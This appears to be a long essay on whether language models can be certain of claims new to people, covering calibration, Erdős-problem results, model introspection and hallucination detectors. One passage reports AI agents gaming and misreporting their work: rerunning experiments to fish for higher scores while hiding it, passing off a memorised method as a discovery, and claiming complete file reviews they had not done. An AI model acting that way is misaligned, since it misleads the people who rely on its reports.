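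The disagreement depends partly on what "systematic" means. The laws of quantum mechanics determine whether a compound is stable, so most discoveries in chemistry are systematic if a systematic fact is any fact that rules determine. But gpt-oss-20b can't solve the equations for a large crystal, and its training examples only make some formulas more plausible than others, so few of these discoveries are systematic if the model must be able to derive them from rules it has learned. Kalai and Vempala's category describes the world, and the frontier is a better description of the model's situation.

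Abduction explains how somebody arrives at a hypothesis better than it explains why anyone should believe it. Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, but chemists accept it because a great deal of later evidence fits. Rain would explain a wet street, but so would a burst pipe. A model that thinks of rain has a reasonable hypothesis, and can become confident of it only by ruling out the pipe. Abduction can produce a hypothesis that is new to everyone, but the hypothesis usually isn't certain until somebody tests it.

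### When patterns fail

A pattern can hold just as well in a new population and still give the wrong confidence. Suppose a network classifies 90% of men's retinas and 90% of women's correctly. If half the patients are men, a photograph that it labels male has a 90% chance of being a man's. At a hospital where only 100 of 1,000 patients are men, the network labels 90 of the men male, but also 90 of the 900 women, so the chance falls to 50%. Adjusting for the new proportion would correct the network's confidence.

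Confounding is harder to spot. Suppose one clinic in the training data treats mostly men and uses an older camera. A network could learn to recognise the camera instead of anything in the eye. It would still do well on held-out photographs from the same clinics, because the camera would predict sex there too. Only photographs from elsewhere would reveal the problem. Similarly, human editors might have left some trace in the wording of BrainBench's false results. The models performed poorly on isolated sentences, which suggests that such traces explain at most a small part of their success.

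Other failures are genuine exceptions. About 6,500 species of mammal are alive today, and all but five give birth to live young. Someone who knew how every mammal except the platypus reproduces could have been over 99.9% confident that the platypus gives birth to live young, and would have been wrong. That inference was reasonable, but the platypus also has a bill and webbed feet. Someone who noticed these should have been less confident, although it isn't obvious how much less.

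### Why calibration doesn't settle a single case

Some of the predictions that a calibrated model makes with 90% confidence can be more likely to be true than others. Suppose a program makes 1,000 such predictions, 800 about proteins that work alone and 200 about proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule. If it is right about 780 of the first group and 120 of the second, it is right 90% of the time overall, but 97.5% of the time for the first group and only 60% for the second. A biologist who knows that a protein belongs to the second group should therefore be 60% confident in the program's prediction about it.

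Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every prediction belongs to many classes, and their success rates can differ. Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer tested cases, and a class containing only the prediction itself has no track record.

Even when the class is clear, near-certainty takes a lot of testing. If a model's predictions were wrong one time in 1,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 independent predictions right in a row. So after 3,000 straight successes, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million, with the same confidence, would take about three million straight successes. The new case also has to resemble the tested ones. A proof doesn't need such a track record, because each step can be checked on its own.

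This kind of evidence is useful only if the report includes every test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its own method being slower, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

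Both models reported better results than that because they had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. If the score of a useless method varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two points above the average, so repeating runs is an easy way to find a pattern in noise. The models' reasoning shows that they understood the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

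The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in a further test, but Owen and Bye conclude that it mostly relied on its memory of the published method. Its write-up never mentioned this and presented the idea as a discovery.

Misleading reports are common in simpler work too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs they did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. So more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. When a model bases a new claim on its own experiments, readers need the full log of those experiments as well as the model's summary to judge how certain the claim is.

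## Which claims can be both certain to a model and new to people

The case for the thesis comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A model can be justifiably certain of a claim only if the information available to it settles the claim, or very nearly does.
2. If a model observes nothing new, the only information available to it is in its training data and its prompt.
3. If the training data or the prompt state a claim, the claim is not new to people.
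4. If they settle a claim without stating it, the model has to derive the claim to be justifiably certain of it.
5. So if a model observes nothing new and is justifiably certain of a claim that is new to people, it derived the claim.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 4 is nearly true by definition, because derivation includes deduction, calculation, joining records and generalising. The other three premises are open to objections. The objection to premise 1 is that a model whose sources all repeat the same mistake can have excellent reasons to be certain of something untrue. The objection to premise 2 is that a model may have some access to its own workings that no text could give it, and the objection to premise 3 is that a record can exist without anyone remembering it. One can also doubt that a model's certainty is ever knowledge, but that doubt doesn't affect any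 of the premises.

### Six kinds of claim

How confident a model can justifiably be depends on where its certainty comes from.

| Kind of claim | Source of certainty | Highest warranted confidence | What makes it new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished calculation | Reliable steps and an independent check | Practically 100% | Nobody had done the calculation |
| Machine-checked theorem | A proof checker that examines every step | Practically 100% for the formal statement, less for its intended meaning | Nobody had found a proof |
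| Informal proof | The prover's track record and expert readers | Close to 100% after enough experts have checked it, much less before | Nobody had found a proof |
| Joined records | Reliable records and a strong link between them | Over 99.99% with a strict link and enough independent records, perhaps 50% for a causal chain | Nobody had put the records together |
| Statistical prediction | Success in similar cases | The success rate in the most relevant class, such as 90% for AlphaFold's most confident positions | Nobody had measured this case |
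| Unrecorded single fact | None | The prior, such as 1/365 for a birthday | Nobody recorded it |

A claim can move from one row to another, as when someone formalises an informal proof and a machine checks it, and the difference in confidence can be large. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its Gemini-based mathematics agent, on 700 apparently unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 212 answers passed Aletheia's own checking step. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so a proof that had passed Aletheia's check had only about a 32% chance of being correct.

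Newer systems do better. The First Proof project gives AI systems batches of ten research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a system called ProofCouncil met the project's standard of correctness on nine of the ten problems in the third batch, from October 2026.

### Sound reasoning from false premises

In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, with a mistake at the 528th that nobody noticed until the 1940s. A model trained only on books from 1900 could have recalled all 707 digits and added them up. Even if it added them correctly, the total would almost certainly have been wrong.

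Such a model would have had good reason to be certain, since no book contradicted Shanks. Repeating the addition wouldn't have exposed the mistake, but calculating π again would have, because the model would then have derived the digits instead of recalling them. Premise 1 therefore needs to be qualified, since the information settles the claim only if the records are right.

A model can also be wrong about what a question means. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not intended, and many of those were trivial. Sometimes the mistake was in the question. Aletheia solved problem 75 as listed, and the list had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but his wording there was flawed. A proof checker would have accepted a formal version of that solution because the reasoning was sound.

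### Totals from public tables

Suppose 400 towns have each published their population to the nearest hundred, and nobody has added up the figures. A model adds them up and gets 3,412,700. The total is an empirical claim that the model reached by calculation, and it may well be new, though not very interesting.

The model can be practically certain that the published figures add up to 3,412,700, but not that 3,412,700 people live in these towns. Each figure may be off by up to 50 because of rounding, and with 400 such errors the sum has about a 95% chance of being within 1,130 of the unrounded total. The towns may also have missed people. If they all missed one person in 50, the true total would be about 70,000 higher, and checking the addition would not reveal the error.

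### A model's reports about itself

Most facts about how a new model behaves do not appear in any text, because people wrote its training data before the model existed. The information argument allows that a model could still know such facts, because the random numbers used in training affect its behaviour. Those numbers are unrelated to facts about the outside world, such as facts about a shepherd.

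In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from training data alone. They tested for it by asking models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as whether the model would continue a given number sequence with an odd or an even number. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

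This improvement could have come from the examples alone, so Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to predict a different model, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although both had trained on the same examples and GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed too. The model may make these predictions by internally working out its answer and then a property of that answer. This would be a kind of derivation that starts from the model's own weights. The models struggled to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

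*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this kind of evidence. A model may predict its own behavior better than a second model does simply because the second, trained on different data, is poorly suited to learning that behavior. The paper also notes that the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection.

More recent experiments alter a model's internal activity directly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered the network's activity while it processed one of them. The words stayed the same, so the prompt contained no clue. When asked which sentence it was, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the alteration a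 few layers later in the network.

The model was therefore reporting a fact that no text recorded, but the task may have been easier than it sounds. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the network's activity just before the answer, and it was right 99.1% of the time. In an early version of OLMo, trained on only 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were still guesses. The alteration is evidently easy to detect in the network's activity, so a model that can report it may still be unable to report how it reaches its ordinary answers.

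Premise 2 is therefore false for some facts about the model itself. The altered activity is like a thermometer reading, so the thesis has to exempt it as it does other observations. This exception matters little, because people can usually learn such facts more reliably in another way. For example, they can find out whether Llama would continue a sequence with an odd number by giving it the sequence.

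### The Erdős problems

A model that derives a theorem still has to search what people have written to find out whether the theorem is new.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website Erdős Problems, which lists more than 1,000 of Erdős's questions as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted it.

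Bloom warns on his site that a problem's open status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that he may not know all the literature. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who did the searches, write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in practice meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Some solutions were very hard to find. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. The published review of the 1961 paper did not mention it.

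Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to look for existing solutions, so they knew the solutions it found were not new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, whose experience appears in the same collection, asked it to solve a problem about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon and had probably reproduced the proof from memory.

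At Christmas, another supposedly new result turned out to be already known. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an unsolved Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

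In January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that one may exist, since no search can rule it out. Lean had verified the proof, so people could be more certain that it was correct than that it was new.

A failed search lowers the chance that an open problem has a forgotten solution, and rough numbers can illustrate by how much. Suppose half of all obscure problems marked open have a forgotten solution, and a careful search finds such a solution 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a forgotten solution exists falls from 50% to about 17%. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, it falls to about 4%. For a famous problem that started with only a 2% chance, one failed search reduces it to about 0.4%.

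### Found or new

Mathematicians now use more precise labels for what a model has contributed. Aletheia answered 13 problems correctly and as Erdős meant them, and Feng and colleagues divided these into four groups.

| Label | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 2 | No earlier solution turned up |
| Partial AI solution | 3 | The same, but for one part of a problem |
| Independent rediscovery | 3 | Aletheia worked out a solution, and people then found another in print |
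| Literature identification | 5 | Aletheia found that a published solution existed |

Only the first two groups, five problems in all, count as apparently new. The number was once as high as nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts looked more closely at the literature. They took longer to settle whether the solutions were new and whether they answered the intended question than to check the proofs. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had solved even the remaining problems years ago and thought the results too minor to publish.

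They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They read through Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied the rediscovered solutions, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public wiki to track such contributions. Bloom said on the Lean Zulip forum (2026) that his site now takes each problem's status directly from the wiki, though he still manually sets the colour that marks it as open or solved. Scientific American reported that, by the wiki's count, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that already existed.

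Proof checkers can't identify which theorems are new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rejects the idea that a theorem is new if it is missing from Mathlib, the main library of the proof checker Lean. Many published results have never been formalised, and many trivial statements are missing because nobody needed them.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that amounts to real research. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem and would hardly have missed an earlier disproof, so the result was new. But some of what went into it was already known, and one of the mathematicians in *Remarks on the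 disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) objects that the model's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature.

For the thesis to hold, forgotten proofs have to count as something people already have, like the weather station's unread log. Otherwise, GPT-5 could have become certain of something new just by remembering Alon's paper. Counting them this way makes premise 3 true by stipulation, but it also means nobody can be quite sure which claims the thesis covers.

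### Whether a model's certainty is knowledge

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects that an important theorem may soon have a verified proof that nobody can explain. Would anyone then know that the theorem was true? Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything, but the question of knowledge also arises for people who rely on one.

Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't defend it. Under this view, called reliabilism, a model can know the product of two 30-digit numbers if it multiplies them carefully and checks the result. If the model gives the shepherd's birthday correctly, it still doesn't know the date, because the same method would give the wrong date for almost every other shepherd.

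The verdict depends on how one describes the process. "Accepting proofs that Aletheia approves" was right about 32% of the time, while "accepting proofs that pass Lean" is almost perfectly reliable, and both descriptions could fit the same proof. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It closely resembles the reference class problem for predictions, and the sensible answer is similarly to use the narrowest description that has a good track record. For a proof that has passed Lean, that means judging it by Lean's reliability.

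Other philosophers think that knowing something also requires having reasons to believe it. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argued that Norman doesn't know this, because from Norman's point of view the belief is no better than a hunch.

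By this standard, models do best with calculations and proofs, because they can write out steps that people can check. The model needn't have reached the claim by those steps. GPT-5's copy of Alon's proof is as good a reason to believe the theorem as the original. AlphaFold is more like Norman, since it gives accurate structures without an argument that a biologist could follow. But the biologist can point to thousands of tested predictions, and so, on this view, may know something about a protein that AlphaFold does not.

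A mathematician who can't follow a machine-checked proof still has good reason to believe the theorem if the proof checker Lean accepted the proof and the mathematician has checked the statement, although this doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians have faced this situation since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand.

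Reliabilism gives the better account of whether a new claim deserves belief, because a reliable method doesn't become less reliable when its user can't explain it. But people still need reasons to believe that a method is reliable. They can't look up whether a new claim is true, so they have to rely on steps they can check or the method's record on similar cases.

Tao argues that a solution should also be clearly explained, and that other mathematicians should understand it and build it into the theory of their field. He finds that AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the most original ones only briefly. Someone who relies on such a proof may know that the theorem is true but be unable to apply the proof's main idea to another problem.

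## How to tell a recalled answer from a derived one

A model that writes a chain of thought before answering may seem to be deriving the answer when it is only recalling it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, using short factual questions that mostly required a single fact. Reasoning helped all three models, even though there was hardly anything to derive. It did not appear to help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so the improvement probably came mostly from better recall.

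One reason is that extra tokens allow more computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original reasoning's length. The model's accuracy on one set of 1,000 questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Using the sentence only once helped less, and repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

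Recalling related facts also makes it easier for a model to recall the right one. Without reasoning, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model its own list without the tenth king, and it was right again. When they replaced the list with meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Nobody can deduce the tenth king from the first nine, so the list must have helped the model remember him.

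This kind of priming is risky because the model may make up the related facts. On the same 1,000 questions, chains of thought whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared chains for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them and fitted a line with a slope of 0.84. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts make a right answer less likely, but some of the rates came from as few as ten chains, and noise in them would also lower the slope.

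A chain of thought doesn't prove that a model derived its answer, and a model can also derive an answer without one. Some recent models, for example, can multiply 3-digit numbers with no visible working. Asking the model how it got its answer is also unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) looked at answers that a suggestion in the prompt had influenced. In 59% of these training examples, the model ended by saying that it hadn't relied on any suggestion. If models often fail to report the influence of text in the prompt, there is little reason to trust their reports about text they saw in training.

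### Changing the problem

A simple test for a memorised answer is to change the question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes changing one number in a problem the model can already solve. If the model relies on memory, it may repeat the old answer. As a control, the researchers also reword the problem without changing its meaning.

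Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school mathematics problems and on versions with different names and numbers, taken from a test set called GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, whereas some earlier models had lost up to 15%. A model that recited the old answers would have got nearly all the changed problems wrong. However, the changed versions were already public when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, so new ones would be a safer test.

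A fall in accuracy when a problem's numbers are changed doesn't prove that a model was reciting answers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers changes the mathematical problem, and 17% of 43 is harder to work out than 20% of 50. The wrong answers are more informative than the fall in accuracy.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles with invented ones. The new details were kept consistent, so the numbers of dead and injured, for instance, still added up to the total. Nine models answered questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, every model did worse with the invented details, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers were the answer from the real article. The models evidently reasoned better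 about familiar things, but they rarely recited a stored answer.

Researchers can also test a model on material that appeared after its training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test set. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. On a newer set, it completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. When one MATH-500 prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, continued the question with the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

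A model that completes a problem like this has memorised the question, but it might still work out the answer when shown all of it. A recent date isn't conclusive either, because a result published this year may repeat a remark from a 1961 paper. Wu and colleagues avoided both problems by generating random arithmetic problems. Qwen's accuracy on these fell steadily as the number of steps grew, as expected if it was calculating and could make a mistake at any step.

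Behavioural tests require only the model's answers, so anyone can run them on a commercial model. But they show how the model handles a family of similar problems, and a new theorem may have no close variant with a known answer.

### Tracing the training data

Data tracing starts from a particular answer and looks for the training documents that made the model more likely to give it. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Repeating this for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training document z on a question and its answer z′ as

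I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is lower for texts to which the model assigns a higher probability. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and H describes the curvature of the average loss over the training data. Roughly, the score is high if training on z also made the model better at predicting z′. The method then ranks documents by score.

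Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare recall with reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ranked 5 million training documents for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though they counted an answer as found if its steps, 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, appeared in separate documents.

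The most influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method rather than the answer. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating slopes. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers.

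The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data and might have missed rare documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but did not rank in the top 500.

Later work gives more reason for caution about the method. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, then kept only the facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them, so they knew the source of each fact. But at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. With one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half. So if an answer is missing from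 the top documents, that is weak evidence that the model derived it. These models were much smaller than those of Ruis and colleagues, and the method may work better on larger ones.

Removing the supporting sentences also had surprisingly little effect. Of the facts that Wikipedia supported well, 20.5% counted as known with the sentences and 17.3% without them. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the test was multiple-choice, but the data probably contained other traces of some of these facts.

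Checking influence scores by retraining takes a lot of computing, even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that it took about 5,700 GPU-hours in a study of how models learn grammar. Tracing also requires the training data, which most developers keep private.

### Looking inside the network

In internal tests, researchers record the network's activity while it processes two groups of questions, one meant to require recall and the other reasoning. They then look for parts of the network or patterns of activity that distinguish the two groups.

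Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on recall and reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles in which the model had to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers then switched off the layers, attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) and individual units most associated with each task.

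| Parts switched off | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

This apparently clean separation rests on only 30 questions of each kind, so a fall of 15% is at most four or five questions. It is even less clear where recall and reasoning happen in the model. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and later ones reasoning, but in their cross-validated results the reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, while the recall layers included 17, 19 and 25.

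Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a single direction in the network's activity, meaning a weighted sum of the activity of all units in a layer. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, one such direction distinguished 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. But a program that used only the words in the questions was 96% accurate, so the direction may mostly reflect the topic. The best direction was also quite different in a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning, with an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to the original, where 1 would mean no change. Anyone using such a detector would have to refit it after each round of training.

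Both studies sorted questions by type, not by how the model had answered each one. Nabi counted all the mathematics problems as reasoning, but some came from MATH-500, much of which an earlier Qwen model had memorised. A detector trained on these labels might classify a memorised solution as reasoning just because it is about mathematics.

### Labelling the steps

Even a perfect test would show that most answers involve both recall and derivation. A model has to recall the multiplication table and the method to multiply two large numbers, and it has to recall two records before it can join them.

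Recall can involve calculation too. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the sums in the training data wrong. The networks memorised the wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly. One network learned, for example, that 3536 + 4028 is 6108, when the correct sum is 7564. But partway through the network, the researchers could read off the correct first digit for about half of the memorised sums, and the memorised first digit for only about 10%. The final layer then produced the memorised digit. An internal test could therefore detect a real calculation behind an answer that the model had memorised.

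This is a good objection to labelling whole answers, but one can label each step separately. Li, Chen and colleagues went further in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (2025) and scored individual tokens written by OLMo 2, a model with public training data. A token's score is high if the alternatives to which the model gave the highest probability were also the most common in similar contexts in the training data.

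In one example from Li and colleagues, Rick kills 15 cougars one night. The next day he kills three fewer cougars, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The number of wolves is 3 × 12 = 36, but the model wrote 3 × 3 = 9, multiplying correctly but using the wrong number. In faulty steps like this, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. The score therefore helps locate where the model went wrong by relying on memory, but it isn't reliable, because a common continuation can also be the right one.

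A person can label the claims in a short argument as recalled or derived. Suppose someone asks a model what day of the week it will be 1,286,431 days after the first Moon landing. Probably nobody has worked this out before.

| Step | Label | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The first Moon landing was on 20 July 1969. | Recalled fact | Look in another source |
| That day was a Sunday. | Recalled fact | Look at a calendar for 1969 |
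| Weekdays repeat every seven days, so only the remainder after dividing by 7 matters. | Recalled method | Try it on dates whose weekdays are known |
| 1,286,431 = 7 × 183,775 + 6 | Derived | Multiply and add |
| Six days after a Sunday is a Saturday. | Derived | Count forward |

The labels describe the written argument, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Changing the question can test this. If the question adds one day, the answer should be Sunday. It should also be Sunday if the number of days stays the same but the model is told to assume, falsely, that the landing was on a Monday. A model that had only memorised "Saturday" would get both wrong.

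The labels also help people decide how to check the answer. They need a second source to catch a wrong date for the landing, because repeating the division would only reveal a mistake in the arithmetic.

Whether a step counts as recalled or derived depends on how finely one divides the argument. A fine division includes steps such as 7 × 8 = 56, which the model almost certainly recalls, and at that level nearly every derivation consists of recalled pieces. The answer is still derived, because the training data contained the pieces but not the result of combining them. The model can therefore use its memory and still derive a new claim, which is all the thesis requires.

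## How detectors based on repeated sampling work

A sampling-consistency detector samples several answers to the same question from a model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. It is automatic and does not use the steps of the argument, which take a person's judgement to label.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues described the best-known detector of this kind in *Nature* in 2024. It computes semantic entropy in three steps:

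1. Ask the model the question about ten times. The prompt stays the same, and only the random choice of tokens varies.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Another language model judges this.
3. Find each group's share p of the answers, and compute −Σ p ln p over the groups.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
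|---|---|---|
| All alike | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Groups of six, three and one | 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 | 0.90 |
| All different | 10 × 0.23 | 2.30 |

The user chooses a cut-off, and the detector flags any question that scores above it. Every answer in the table counts equally. The standard version weights answers by the probability the model gave to their words, but counting them equally performed about as well and also works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

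If a model names Paris ten times in ten different wordings, the entropy over wordings is 2.30, as high as if it had named ten different cities, but the entropy over meanings is 0. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, though. When asked when a television service was launched, one model sometimes gave the date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year, and the method counted these as different answers. An even split between the two would score 0.69 even though they don't conflict. The method can also make the opposite mistake. Farquhar and colleagues found that it had treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

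"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method with six open models on five sets of questions. Four sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and real Google searches, and the fifth, SVAMP, contained elementary arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. The prompt asked for a single brief sentence even on the arithmetic problems, so the models had little room to show their working. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles long derivations.

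The method also takes a lot of computation when derivations are long. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy requires roughly ten times as much as a plain answer. That is still little for a one-sentence answer, but ten attempts as long as Claude's 14-million-token search for a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would take 140 million tokens.

### The errors it can catch

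Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when they asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They call such errors arbitrary, but in a different sense from Kalai and Vempala's arbitrary facts. The product of two numbers is a systematic fact, but a model that multiplies unreliably can still give arbitrary answers when asked for it.

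The term "confabulation" is also confusing, because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however the question is worded, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

The method can't catch a common misconception that a model learned from its training data, or a systematic fault in its reasoning, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues state these limits and warn that a low score doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

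### SelfCheckGPT and voting

Semantic entropy gives one score to a whole question, which is awkward when the answer is a page long. An earlier paper, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), scores each sentence separately. It had GPT-3 write a main reply and then 20 more replies to the same prompt. In the most accurate of the paper's five versions of the method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 other replies supports each sentence of the main reply. If 16 of the 20 don't support a sentence, it scores 0.8.

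The SelfCheckGPT paper tested this method on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, mostly biographies, in which 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained an error. The method scored 93.4 at finding these sentences, on a measure where random guessing scores 73 and a perfect detector scores 100. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article scored 93.6, so GPT-3's own samples were almost as useful as Wikipedia on this task. Wikipedia helped more than the samples on a harder task, finding the worst errors in articles that GPT-3 hadn't completely invented.

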